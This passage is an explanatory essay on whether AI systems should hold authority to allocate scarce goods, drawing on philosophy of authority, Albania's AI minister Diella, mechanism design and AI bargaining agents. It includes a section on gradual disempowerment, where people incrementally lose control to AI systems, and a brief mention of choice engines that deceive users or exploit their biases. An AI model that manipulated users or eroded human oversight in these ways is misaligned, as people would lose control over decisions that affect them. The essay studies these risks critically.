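The total rises by £25, but seven of the twelve people are worse off. The average doesn't show this because the three who dislike deciding offset part of what the seven lose. If the system decided only for the five who gain, the total would rise by £67. That isn't possible with a single rota for everyone, but it is possible for things people can settle separately, and the average price is the wrong test for those.

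The example also assumes that the price people put on choosing between gambles applies to parking, but Freundt and colleagues warn that such preferences may depend heavily on context. Other experiments give different figures, and one put the premium for control at 9 to 32 percent. The reasons its participants gave suggested that they overestimated how useful it would be to keep their options open. If so, part of the premium reflects a mistake that better information might correct.

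Prices also depend on what people can afford. A junior colleague may offer half as much as a director for the same say because she earns half as much, but that doesn't mean her say matters half as much. Prices can change over time too. After five years under an AI system, the colleagues might pay nothing to go back to arguing decisions out themselves, either because they had never needed to or because they had forgotten what having some influence was like.

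Being willing to pay a lot to make a decision doesn't give someone the right to make it, since many people would pay to decide things for others. The eight seniors might pay a great deal to keep control of the car park, but much of what they'd be paying for is control over where the juniors park.

A person who has a right to decide keeps it even if she would sell it for very little. A citizen who would sell her vote for £5 still has it until she gives it up, and most countries wouldn't let her sell it. Governments sometimes force people to sell their property, for example when a house stands in the way of a new road. The owner gets the market value, but a neighbour couldn't take the house by paying the same amount, because he lacks the government's authority. An AI system that offered the colleagues fair compensation for their say would need such authority too.

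## Does deciding better give a right to decide?

Authority is a right to make decisions that other people have a duty to follow. A robber has power without authority, because his victims have no duty to hand over their wallets. A nutritionist has expertise, and her clients may be foolish to ignore her, but she has no authority to order them to follow her advice. An AI system that divided parking better than the twelve colleagues do would have expertise, but philosophers disagree about what else it would need before the colleagues had a duty to park in the spaces it assigned.

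### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz makes the best case that deciding better can be enough to give a right to decide. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that authorities exist to serve the people they govern, a view he calls the "service conception". On this view, an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves what to do. They need not have voted for it or consented to it.

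Raz models authority on an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute ask her to settle it, and she should base her decision on the reasons that apply to them, such as who did the work and what they agreed. Her ruling then replaces those reasons, so a party who weighs it against his own view of the case has missed the point of having an arbitrator.

Suppose a colleague misjudges whether someone should have a space in 30 percent of cases, and an AI system misjudges this in 10 percent. If she always follows the system, she is wrong 10 percent of the time. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she is wrong 30 percent of the time, as if she had never consulted it. She can be wrong less than 10 percent of the time only if she can tell which of their disagreements are the system's mistakes.

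Raz says an authority might do better than the people under it because it may know more, be less prone to bias, spare people the strain of deciding, or coordinate people who can't coordinate themselves. An AI allocator could conceivably have all of these advantages.

The argument is stronger here than paternalism because the reasons that count include duties to other people. Nobody could impose a rota on the eight seniors for their own good. But if they have a duty to take no more than a fair share of the parking, and the rota is a better guide to that share than their own judgement, then under the service conception the rota can bind them.

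In a later article, *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added the proviso that the matter must be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one. A brother and sister dividing a dead parent's belongings could reasonably say the same about who gets the piano. The colleagues would find that hard to say about parking spaces, so if an AI system did divide them better, the proviso would probably not be a reason to let the colleagues keep deciding each month.

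Two other features of the account limit the authority an AI system could claim. Authority on this view is piecemeal, so a body can have it over some people and matters but not others. Raz thought that a drug safety regulator might not have authority over an expert who knows more about drugs. People must also be able to find out that an authority is legitimate, or they would follow the right one only by luck. A language model whose rankings change from one run to the next gives them little reason for confidence. People who disagree about fairness also have no agreed test of which divisions are better. Das points out that institutions often set priorities that match none of economists' standard measures of welfare.

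The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects in *Authority and Reasons* (2010) that you may have excellent reasons to follow someone's directives without owing them obedience. A bad cook does better by treating a recipe as binding, yet wrongs nobody by leaving out the salt. Darwall seems right about cooking, but sharing is different because other people have a stake in it. If the rota is the best available guide to what the seniors owe the juniors, the seniors wrong the juniors by ignoring it. The AI system itself may have no right to give orders, and an equally good rota drawn up by the receptionist would bind the seniors just as much.

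### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that being right about political decisions does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. The traditional case for rule by the wise is that some political decisions are better than others, a few people know which ones, and those few should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to grant that the wise exist. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from their wisdom to their right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

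Estlund argues that authority over people must be justified in terms acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by the educated does not meet this standard, even if education improves political judgement. Educated people may share biases from their class or upbringing, and those biases might do more harm than their education does good. Critics do not need to prove this, because a reasonable person could suspect it. A reasonable person could also suspect an AI system, since it may outperform people on every test its designers thought of and still have a fault that none of those tests measured.

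An advocate of AI could answer that elections also put people under rules they never accepted, made by voters with biases of their own. Estlund defends elections on the ground that an equal vote doesn't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's. Choosing laws by lottery wouldn't either, so he adds that democratic decisions tend to be better than random ones. Accuracy therefore matters on his view, but it gives authority only to a procedure that reasonable people can accept. Most of the language models that Shi and colleagues tested did worse than a random draw, so they would fail on accuracy alone.

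Estlund also allows that people can sometimes come under an authority they have refused. In one of his examples, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger can't escape the duty by refusing to recognise her authority, because the refusal is wrong. An AI system might acquire authority in the same way if it were the only thing able to match blood supplies to hospitals in time after an earthquake. But the example depends on there being an emergency and no one else to take charge, and neither is true when an office divides up eight parking spaces.

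Estlund's account is weakest in its use of the word "reasonable". If only reasonable objections count, someone has to decide which objections are reasonable, and an AI enthusiast could dismiss everyone who distrusts AI as unreasonable. Estlund can't let experts decide, because that would give them the power his account denies them.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano defends democracy by arguing that people are owed equal treatment they can see. *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the idea that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what this requires in practice, make mistakes, and tend to favour people like themselves in their judgements. Anyone who makes the shared rules alone will therefore probably neglect some people's interests, and will also treat other people's judgement as inferior. Giving everyone an equal say avoids both problems, and everyone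 can see that it does.

An AI system with no interests of its own might not be accused of favouring people like itself. It would still have to satisfy people who disagree with its view of fairness, and they couldn't tell from the parking rota alone that it had treated them as equals. Suppose two colleagues each get eight months of parking, one because of a bad knee and the other because of a long commute. A third colleague thinks need should count for more, but she gets six months under a view of fairness she had no chance to contest.

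Christiano's argument doesn't help the eight seniors much either. He holds that a democracy loses some of its authority over a persistent minority, a group outvoted on almost everything, because members of that group can no longer see themselves as having an equal say. The four juniors who lose the argument every month are a small example. But that doesn't mean an AI system should decide, because the office could instead give the juniors more influence, for instance by letting everyone choose spaces in an order that reverses each month.

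Richard Arneson disputes that people are owed a say at all. A vote is a small amount of power over others, and he argues that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them produces better results than the alternatives. If an AI system would produce better results, he could say that letting it decide takes nothing from voters that they were entitled to. This position is consistent, but it makes the right to vote depend on a forecast, which would give the forecasters a great deal of influence.

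Another reply is that AI could give everybody an equal say. Das describes a 2019 system in which people with a stake in an allocation each build a computer model of their own views, and the models vote on what to do. Such a system would count the juniors' and seniors' opinions equally. But a model of last year's opinions doesn't listen to arguments, propose options that aren't on the ballot or persuade neighbours, as a voter can. To have a say, people would at least need to be able to revise their models and vote on whether to keep using them.

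In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano combines expertise with equality by having citizens choose society's aims and leave much of the choice of means to legislators and specialists. On this model, an AI system could take over much of the specialists' work. However, the line between aims and means is not fixed. The instruction to favour "people who need to drive" sounds like an aim, but a system has to decide whether a ninety-minute bus journey counts as need, and that decision determines who gets a parking space.

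### Rule by algorithm

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies Estlund's argument about experts to computers. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms limit people's ability to take part in public decisions and understand them. He worries more about people being unable to follow how a system reached its decision than about governments collecting data in secret. A procedure that people can't understand or contribute to is hard to justify to them, even if it gives good results.

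Danaher is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them. Resisting them means giving up real benefits, which may include saved lives when the decision concerns organs or ambulances. Human reviewers could check the decisions, but not very well if they can't follow the reasoning. People might use technology to improve their own abilities, but probably not quickly enough to keep up with the systems.

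Human decisions can be opaque too. A jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and few of the juniors could explain why the monthly argument ends as it does. A good allocator can also be easy to understand, as the one-line rule from the flower experiments was. Danaher's objection is strongest where no easily understood rule does nearly as well as the system.

The philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, including power over what they may have. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he argues that whether such power is justified depends on what it is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. A good rota addresses only the first of these. The office would also need a fair process for applying the rota and correcting its errors, and the person who installed it would need to be entitled to do so.

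In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar argues that those who govern by opaque systems owe an explanation to the whole community, as well as to the individuals they decide about. A colleague who is told why she lost her space in March can check her own case, but she would need to see how the system treats everybody to tell whether the same people lose every month or the director's friends never lose. Lazar's question about who holds the power is easy to overlook when a machine appears to be making the decision, but it turned out to be the main question in Albania.

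### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. He put it in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which a government buys goods and services. Corruption in tenders for these contracts is a serious problem in Albania. According to the Tirana Times, Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption."

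The case for Diella resembled the general argument for handing allocation to AI. The argument was that officials had divided public money badly and a machine would do it honestly, so the machine should decide. Parliament had little chance to examine this reasoning, because opposition members disrupted the session at which Rama presented Diella and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

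Diella had begun work in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's public services website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Its promotion to minister didn't obviously change what it could do. In February 2026, Shehu described it in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. No public evidence has emerged since that Diella has awarded a tender.

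Legally, the prime minister controlled Diella. The presidential decree appointing Rama also gave him direct responsibility for it, the Tirana Times reported. AKSHI, which ran the system, was an office under his authority. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, had less control than Rama or AKSHI. Shehu reports that she had signed a contract for a year's use on e-Albania, and she says nobody told her that her likeness would become a minister. She sued for €1 million. The government says her claim has no basis.

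In December 2025, three months after the announcement, a special court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of rigging the agency's tenders. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, IntelliNews reported, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The prosecutors allege that officials took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, and court proceedings had led to orders to seize more than €40 million in assets. Nobody had yet been indicted, and the contract for developing Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

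The accusations show that an incorruptible evaluator might achieve little by itself, though they don't show that AI can't reduce corruption, since Diella never had the chance to try. The Tirana Times reports that, according to prosecutors, the suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, and some businessmen took part in tenders only for show. A machine that compared the bids perfectly would still have compared sham bids with real ones, and it wouldn't have detected why a losing company had withdrawn its appeal.

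Giving Diella the final decision would also have made AKSHI more powerful. Whoever runs such a system can influence its criteria, the records it receives and the software version in use without intervening in individual decisions. A dishonest official who evaluates bids has to tamper with them one at a time, whereas a dishonest administrator could bias every tender in the country by changing one setting. People can bribe the administrators even if, as Rama said, nobody can bribe a chatbot, which is probably true. Replacing many evaluators with one system also reduces the number of people someone would need to bribe.

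By late 2026 the government had changed its account of what AI would do. In September the economy minister set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Under this system, Diella will keep a virtual file on each company so that bidders no longer have to collect their paperwork. Technology is to support every stage while people make the decisions, according to the government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

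Rama also announced a second AI assistant, called Gjoni, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. He contrasted this with early fears that the process would be hidden inside Diella, according to *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026). Albania's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister in its headline that day, but its report described a role much closer to advising on allocation than imposing it (Kalemi, 2026). A right to inspect the papers is also better protection than a promise that the machine can't be bribed, if companies aren't too frightened to use that right.

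### Losing decisions one at a time

Albania could easily scale back Diella's role because officials had never stopped awarding the contracts. A government that had relied on such a system for ten years might find that much harder. Even if each transfer of a decision to AI looks justified by itself, together they can add up to a loss of control that nobody would have chosen.

Suppose a town runs ten allocation schemes, such as social housing and nursery places, and hands them to an AI system one by one. Each transfer saves £100,000 a year. Staff who run one scheme can learn to run another in a few weeks, so the town can take any scheme back as long as people still run at least three. After seven transfers, it can still do so. The eighth saves another £100,000 a year but leaves people running only two schemes, so the town can no longer take back any of the other eight. An official who only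 compares the AI's divisions with the staff's will approve the eighth transfer for the same reasons as the seventh.

The supplier of the system might then double its fee. The budget showed the savings every year but not the value of being able to refuse, which became clear only when the town needed it. Measures of efficiency generally omit this value because they record how well an arrangement works when everyone behaves as expected. A community's political autonomy depends on what it can still do when a supplier, an official or another country turns against it. A town may reasonably pay every year to keep that ability, much as it pays for a fire brigade in years without fires.

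Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse to carry out a cruel order. If AI does the work instead, governments and companies have less reason to keep people content, and people have less influence over them through votes and purchases. Losing influence in one area can speed up its loss in another, for example when companies that no longer need many employees use their wealth to shape the law. All of this could happen without an AI system rebelling or a politician planning a coup.

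The argument is a forecast about incentives, and no historical case of a society that ran without human labour exists to support it. Competition may push institutions to adopt AI, but governments have resisted competitive pressure before, for example by banning child labour. People also depend on electricity grids they couldn't rebuild by hand, and few think this has taken away their political freedom, but people still decide who gets the electricity. If they let AI allocate housing, medical care and public money, they also give up some of the means they would need to take those decisions back. They therefore can't judge whether one transfer is reversible without considering the others.

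### What European law requires

European law protects people against some automated decisions, mostly one case at a time. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

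An organisation can't avoid the article simply by having an employee sign off on what the computer produced. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a result.

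The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some that decide who is eligible for public benefits or who gets emergency care first. Designers must make it possible for a person to oversee such a system, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also calls for overseers to be aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much. This addresses part of Danaher's worry about review, but awareness won't help a reviewer who has two minutes for each case.

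A parking space is probably too small a matter for Article 22, unless a disabled colleague can't get to work without one. A company that lost an Albanian tender couldn't rely on such a rule either, because data protection law covers people, not firms. Where the article does apply, it entitles a family to have a person review its place in the housing queue, but it doesn't give the town a right to decide how the queue should work.

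## Can the gains be had without taking the choice away?

An AI system could help the twelve colleagues without having authority over them, either by giving advice they are free to ignore or by making a decision they have handed to it and can take back. Either approach might be a less restrictive alternative to imposing its rota, one that achieves much of the same gain while taking away less choice. The most direct evidence on such alternatives comes from the experiment in which people traded chips with help from an AI adviser, coach or delegate.

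### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind ran the experiment, reported in *Choose Your Agent*, with 243 people in 81 groups of three. In each game, a player made three proposals and answered six. Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser suggested a move and gave its reasons, and the player could send it, change it or ignore it.
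- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself. The player could read its reasons but not stop it.

All three arrangements used the same language model, so any difference between them came from the arrangement, not the AI's skill. Players decided privately at every turn whether to use the help, so someone who delegated one proposal could make the next one alone.

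The table compares the groups with the earlier players who had no AI. The corrected p-values account for the three comparisons, since making more comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance.

| Help available | Share of the maximum gain | Difference | p | Corrected p | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | | | | 21% |
| Adviser | 0.543 | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
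| Coach | 0.563 | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | 0.621 | +0.084 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 19% |

Only access to the delegate raised the surplus noticeably, and that result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level after correction. The comparison is also between players in two separate studies, which is less reliable than a comparison within one study, although both studies used the same recruitment, pay and rules.

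The researchers attribute the adviser's failure to players changing its suggestions. The AI tended to propose large, lopsided trades that left the other side much better off. Suppose it suggests giving six blue chips for four red ones. If the proposer values blue at 20 cents and red at 60, and the other player values blue at 50 and red at 40, the trade gains them $2.60 in total. A cautious proposer who reduces the offer to two blue for two red cuts the joint gain to $1. Players with the adviser sent its offers unchanged only 71 percent of the time, whereas the delegate's offers always went out unchanged.

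This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Players made 729 proposals with the adviser available and 729 with the delegate available. They consulted the adviser on 414 and sent about 292 of its suggestions unchanged, compared with 362 proposals from the delegate. That difference of about 70 offers would explain the result only if players edited or rejected the most valuable suggestions, or if chance contributed. Proposals made with the adviser's help also succeeded only 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unaided proposals in the same games.

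Players who never let the delegate write a proposal each earned 0.218 of the group's maximum gain, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the games without AI. The researchers think the refusers benefited from the better offers that other people's delegates sent them, and credit them with nearly half of the total improvement. The evidence for this is weak (corrected p = 0.16), and players did not earn reliably more when others in their group delegated more often. But nothing in the results suggests that people needed protecting from their own refusal to delegate.

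There is also no sign that forcing people to delegate would have helped. When the AI played every move for all three players in a simulation, it scored 0.595. Groups of people who delegated about half of their proposals and a quarter of their responses did at least as well.

Many players who preferred the adviser said they liked keeping control. Some may have doubted the AI's ability, since they didn't know its record. An office could publish the system's record before asking anyone to delegate. It could also give people a few minutes to veto each delegated decision, though they might then veto the bold trades that made delegation worthwhile.

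### What compulsion can buy

Players in the chip game couldn't see one another's values, and this sort of secrecy limits what any voluntary arrangement can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a single seller and a single buyer. Each knows what an object is worth to them and has only a rough idea of what it is worth to the other, and either might turn out to value it more. No scheme can then meet all four of these conditions:

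- Each person does best by reporting their value honestly.
- Each person, knowing their own value, expects to lose nothing by taking part.
- Nobody outside puts in money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

The theorem still applies when people don't have to be honest. A coordinator could ask them for their true values, then use on their behalf whatever tactics they would have used themselves, and reach the same result. The theorem therefore covers every way of bargaining, including one that an AI system runs.

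In the standard case, the buyer's and the seller's values both lie between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Suppose they are trading a month's parking, and 1 stands for £100. Half the time the buyer values the space more than the seller does, by £33.33 on average. Moving the space in every such case therefore produces a gain of £16.67, or 1/6, averaged over all cases.

Honest answers are hard to get because the seller has a reason to exaggerate and the buyer to understate. One solution is to charge the buyer the value the seller reports and pay the seller the value the buyer reports, so that neither can improve their own price by lying. If the space is worth £40 to the seller and £70 to the buyer, the buyer pays £40, the seller receives £70, and each gains £30. But moving the space created only £30, so someone else has to supply the other £30. The average shortfall is £16.67, which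 equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient voluntary scheme can work with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. If the space moves only when the buyer values it at least *k* more than the seller, the average gain is

1/6 − *k*²/2 + *k*³/3

The best voluntary scheme has *k* = 1/4, which gives 9/64, or £14.06. That is about 84 percent of the maximum.

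A simple game achieves this. Buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. When both play as well as they can against each other, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus £25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus £8.33. A seller who values the item at £40 therefore asks for £51.67. A buyer who values it at £60 offers £48.33, so they miss a trade that would have gained them £20 in total. If the buyer values it at £70, they offer £55 and the two trade at £53.33. The game misses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the possible gain, because the trades it misses are the ones with the smallest gains.

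Compulsory participation can recover the rest. Economists already knew that a scheme could be honest, efficient and free of subsidy if people could not stay out of it. In the parking case, with *b* for the buyer's value and *s* for the seller's, the buyer could pay the seller

1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2

whether or not the space changes hands. Both then do best by telling the truth. But a buyer with a value of £20 expects to lose £6.33, because she usually pays something and rarely gets the space. Any buyer with a value below about £41, or seller with one above about £59, would rather stay out.

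| Scheme | The space moves when | Average gain | Share of the maximum | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of £50 | the buyer's value is above £50 and the seller's is below | £12.50 | 75% | Yes |
| Best voluntary scheme | the buyer's value is at least £25 higher | £14.06 | 84% | Yes |
| Compulsory scheme | the buyer's value is higher | £16.67 | 100% | No |

Here compulsion produces a gain that a voluntary scheme without a subsidy cannot, and no improvement in AI would change that as long as the system has to ask people what things are worth to them. That extra gain averages £2.60 a month, while a price pinned to the noticeboard already secures three-quarters of the possible gain.

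The office could perhaps gain the £2.60 without forcing anyone to take part. People object to the compulsory scheme once they know they are reluctant sellers or half-hearted buyers. Before they know how much they value a space, each expects to gain £8.33 from the compulsory scheme, compared with £7.03 from the best voluntary one. Colleagues who can't predict in January which months they will need to drive might therefore agree to be bound for a year, with the right to leave at the end. This wouldn't persuade someone who already knows she will hardly ever need a space.

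### Ways round the limit

The theorem applies to AI agents too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it to explain why they may fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides, but adds that they may find new ways to overcome the secrecy.

Compulsion isn't needed if the system already has accurate data on what things are worth to people. If past records showed that a space is worth £40 to its holder and £70 to a colleague, the system could suggest a price of £55, and both would have reason to accept. Compulsion adds something only while the system must rely on what people tell it, so an advocate can't argue both that AI already has this information and that it must bind people for trade to be efficient.

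In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave a mediator exact information about what two AI agents valued and told it to maximise their total gains, but a proposal took effect only if both agents accepted it. The results were close to the best possible. People might refuse more often than the agents did, particularly if a proposal looked lopsided.

A stranger way is for people to know less about what the space is worth to them. Suppose the buyer learns only whether it is worth more than £33 to her, and the seller only whether it is worth more than £67 to him. If they trade at £50 whenever her answer is yes and his is no, they achieve 89 percent of the maximum gain. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, calculates that slightly finer categories raise this to 97.5 percent. Some buyers would then pay £50 for a space worth £35 to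 them. An AI system that kept people vague about their own needs to get their agreement would weaken their consent, which is the main advantage of a voluntary scheme.

The most useful exception for the office is joint ownership. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that one person owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer show in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that when people own something jointly, a voluntary scheme can be fully efficient as long as nobody's share is too large. A part-owner may end up either buying the others out or selling to them, so overstating or understating what the object is worth to them can backfire. In *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently*, Yenmez (2012) extends the analysis to several different jointly owned goods, where each person wants one. Full efficiency is possible if the shares are equal, but not if each person owns a separate good.

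The car park resembles the first case if it belongs equally to all twelve colleagues, and the second if each senior colleague owns a space. What compulsion could add therefore depends partly on the old dispute about who is entitled to what. Cramton and colleagues treat an equal chance in a lottery as an equal share, and argue that people would do better to bid than to draw lots. The office would have to decide whether it is acceptable for the best-paid colleagues to win most of the bidding.

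### Rotas, defaults and votes

A published rota stops people competing for the same space without requiring anyone to reveal how much they value it. If the office lets people swap days, they can also make some of the trades that a fixed timetable would miss. For example, someone who works from home on Fridays can offer that day's space to whoever asks first. An AI system could draw up the rota and suggest swaps without the power to enforce either.

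That would work well for the wasted Friday space but badly for the caste system. Voluntary schemes are good at finding surplus because everyone can share in it. When the improvement means moving months of parking from seniors to juniors, the seniors have good reason to refuse, and good advice may only show them how much they would lose. *Choose Your Agent* measured how large the gains were, not how fairly people divided them, so it gives little guidance here.

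The office could make the rota a default that people can opt out of. Automatic enrolment in a savings plan works like this, but leaving a savings plan takes nothing from anyone else, while a colleague who opts out of a parking rota and parks where she likes takes somebody's turn. The default would have to give each person a share, say eight months a year, that she could use, swap or give away, with no right to opt into a larger one. Even then, a lack of objections would be poor evidence of approval, since defaults work partly because people don't get round to changing them.

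The colleagues could also vote on a rule and let the AI apply it. They might agree, for example, that long commutes count double and that the rule lapses after a year unless they renew it. A vote lets the group choose the aim, and it may make people more willing to cooperate than if the same rule were imposed from outside. The rule would still bind the minority, and in this office eight seniors can outvote four juniors every time. If the employer owns the car park, it could require equal turns. That would restrict the seniors as much as an AI's decision would, but it would leave the group as a whole with more choice, because the colleagues could still settle everything else about the parking themselves.

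### Dividing by points

For two people, a published procedure can do much of what an AI allocator promises. Adjusted Winner divides a set of items between two people who each spread the same number of points over them. Suppose a brother and sister are dividing a dead parent's belongings and have 100 points each:

| | Sister | Brother |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | 15 | 60 |
| Painting | 55 | 20 |
| Car | 30 | 20 |

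Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The sister gets the painting and the car, worth 85 points to her, and the brother gets the piano, worth 60 to him. She is ahead, so she passes items to him until they are level, starting with the one that has the lowest ratio of her points to his, which is the car, at 30 to 20. Giving him all of it would put him ahead, but if she gives him half, they finish with 70 points each.

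By their own points, the result is equal, neither would prefer the other's share, and no other division would make one better off without making the other worse off. Bredereck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, point out that these guarantees depend on being able to split an item, which isn't practical with a car. They propose selling some items and sharing the money, within a limit on the cost and trouble of selling. If the car brought in money worth 20 points to each of them, the brother and sister could finish with 67.5 points each, 2.5 fewer than in the division above. In other cases, every available plan may leave someone preferring the other's share. Bredereck and colleagues also cite research on family mediation in which people cared more about privacy, efficiency and getting whole items than about ideal fairness.

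A sibling can gain by lying here too. If the sister guesses her brother's points, she can claim to value the piano at 40 and the painting at 30. The procedure then gives her the painting and the car and him the piano. It stops there because each has 60 points by their stated values. By her real values she has 85 points instead of 70, while he has dropped to 60. An AI system could help them work out what they want and keep each one's points secret from the other. It couldn't easily extend the method to the car park, because Adjusted Winner is designed for two people.

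### An agent for each person

Each person could have their own AI agent to bargain for them, instead of one system deciding for everybody. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the AI company's employees bought and sold belongings this way. A version of the company's Claude model interviewed each of them, usually for less than ten minutes. Their agents then made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking back with anyone. People were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, though one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to his own. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, so they were probably much keener than most people to let AI negotiate for them.

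Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. If the seniors could afford better agents than the juniors, the caste divisions between them might return without anyone noticing, even though each colleague had freely chosen to use an agent.

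Newer agents can bargain very efficiently, but more information doesn't always help them. Erdogan and colleagues had ten recent models trade with copies of themselves. Pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 98 percent of the possible gains when given only which of two goods the other side preferred, but 91 percent when given the other side's exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the exact values, rising from 72 to 86 percent. The largest losses came in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. When the agents were given everyone's exact values, sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, and Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 95 to 64 percent. An office that gave every agent complete information for the sake of openness could end up with more empty spaces.

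Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make bargaining much cheaper, since they can search and haggle for as long as someone pays for the computing. They also warn of congestion, as when employers receive so many AI-assisted job applications that they struggle to choose. They compare an agent that a platform supplies to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is convenient and fits the platform well, but it may steer people towards what suits its owner. An employer's parking agent could do the same.

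Bargaining also can't protect people who aren't part of the deal. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers giving each worker an agent to bargain with their employer over automation. It argues that this would not correct the harm firms do by weakening demand for one another's products, because that harm falls outside any deal between a firm and its own workers. A deal among all the firms would cover it, but too many would have to join and none could check what the others were doing. A city has too many drivers to bargain together as twelve colleagues can, so a common rule about road space may be the only way to include everyone.

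### Choice engines

AI can also ease a shortage by helping people choose for themselves. Sunstein suggests that the law could authorise or require choice engines, which are AI systems that guide consumers. One for commuters might show each colleague how much money and time she spends on driving, including petrol and traffic, and suggest the bus on days when it suits her better. If four of the twelve colleagues took the bus each day, the other eight would each have a space and nobody would need to allocate them. Sunstein thinks the law must also guard against engines that deceive people, or that serve a self-interested owner by exploiting the biases they should correct.

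*Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay replying to Sunstein, argues that even an honest and accurate engine that leaves every option open threatens freedom. To correct a person's choice, the engine has to classify part of it as a bias and part as a real preference, so it sets the standard by which her choices count as good. Her later preferences then develop from choices it has already guided. The better the engine works, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, so after ten years she could still opt out but might no longer have the judgement to make opting out worthwhile.

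The essay cites a study in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on an exam they took without it. This is good evidence that help can interfere with learning, but passing an exam is very different from knowing what one values. The prediction about preferences is harder to test, because a woman who comes to agree with the engine may have been manipulated or may have learned something.

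If the objection is right, it supports giving people help that makes them think first, rather than imposing an allocation, which would leave them with no practice at choosing and no way to opt out. The coach in *Choose Your Agent* made players draft a move before they saw any comments, but only 15 percent of them wanted to use it again.

### What developers tell their models

Whether AI advice leaves people free depends partly on how developers train their models to treat users. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, which defines how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. In a summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI said that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". They should avoid steering users with an agenda, try to understand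 users' goals, and offer criticism where appropriate. The rules also balance users' autonomy against the risk of helping someone cause harm or abuse.

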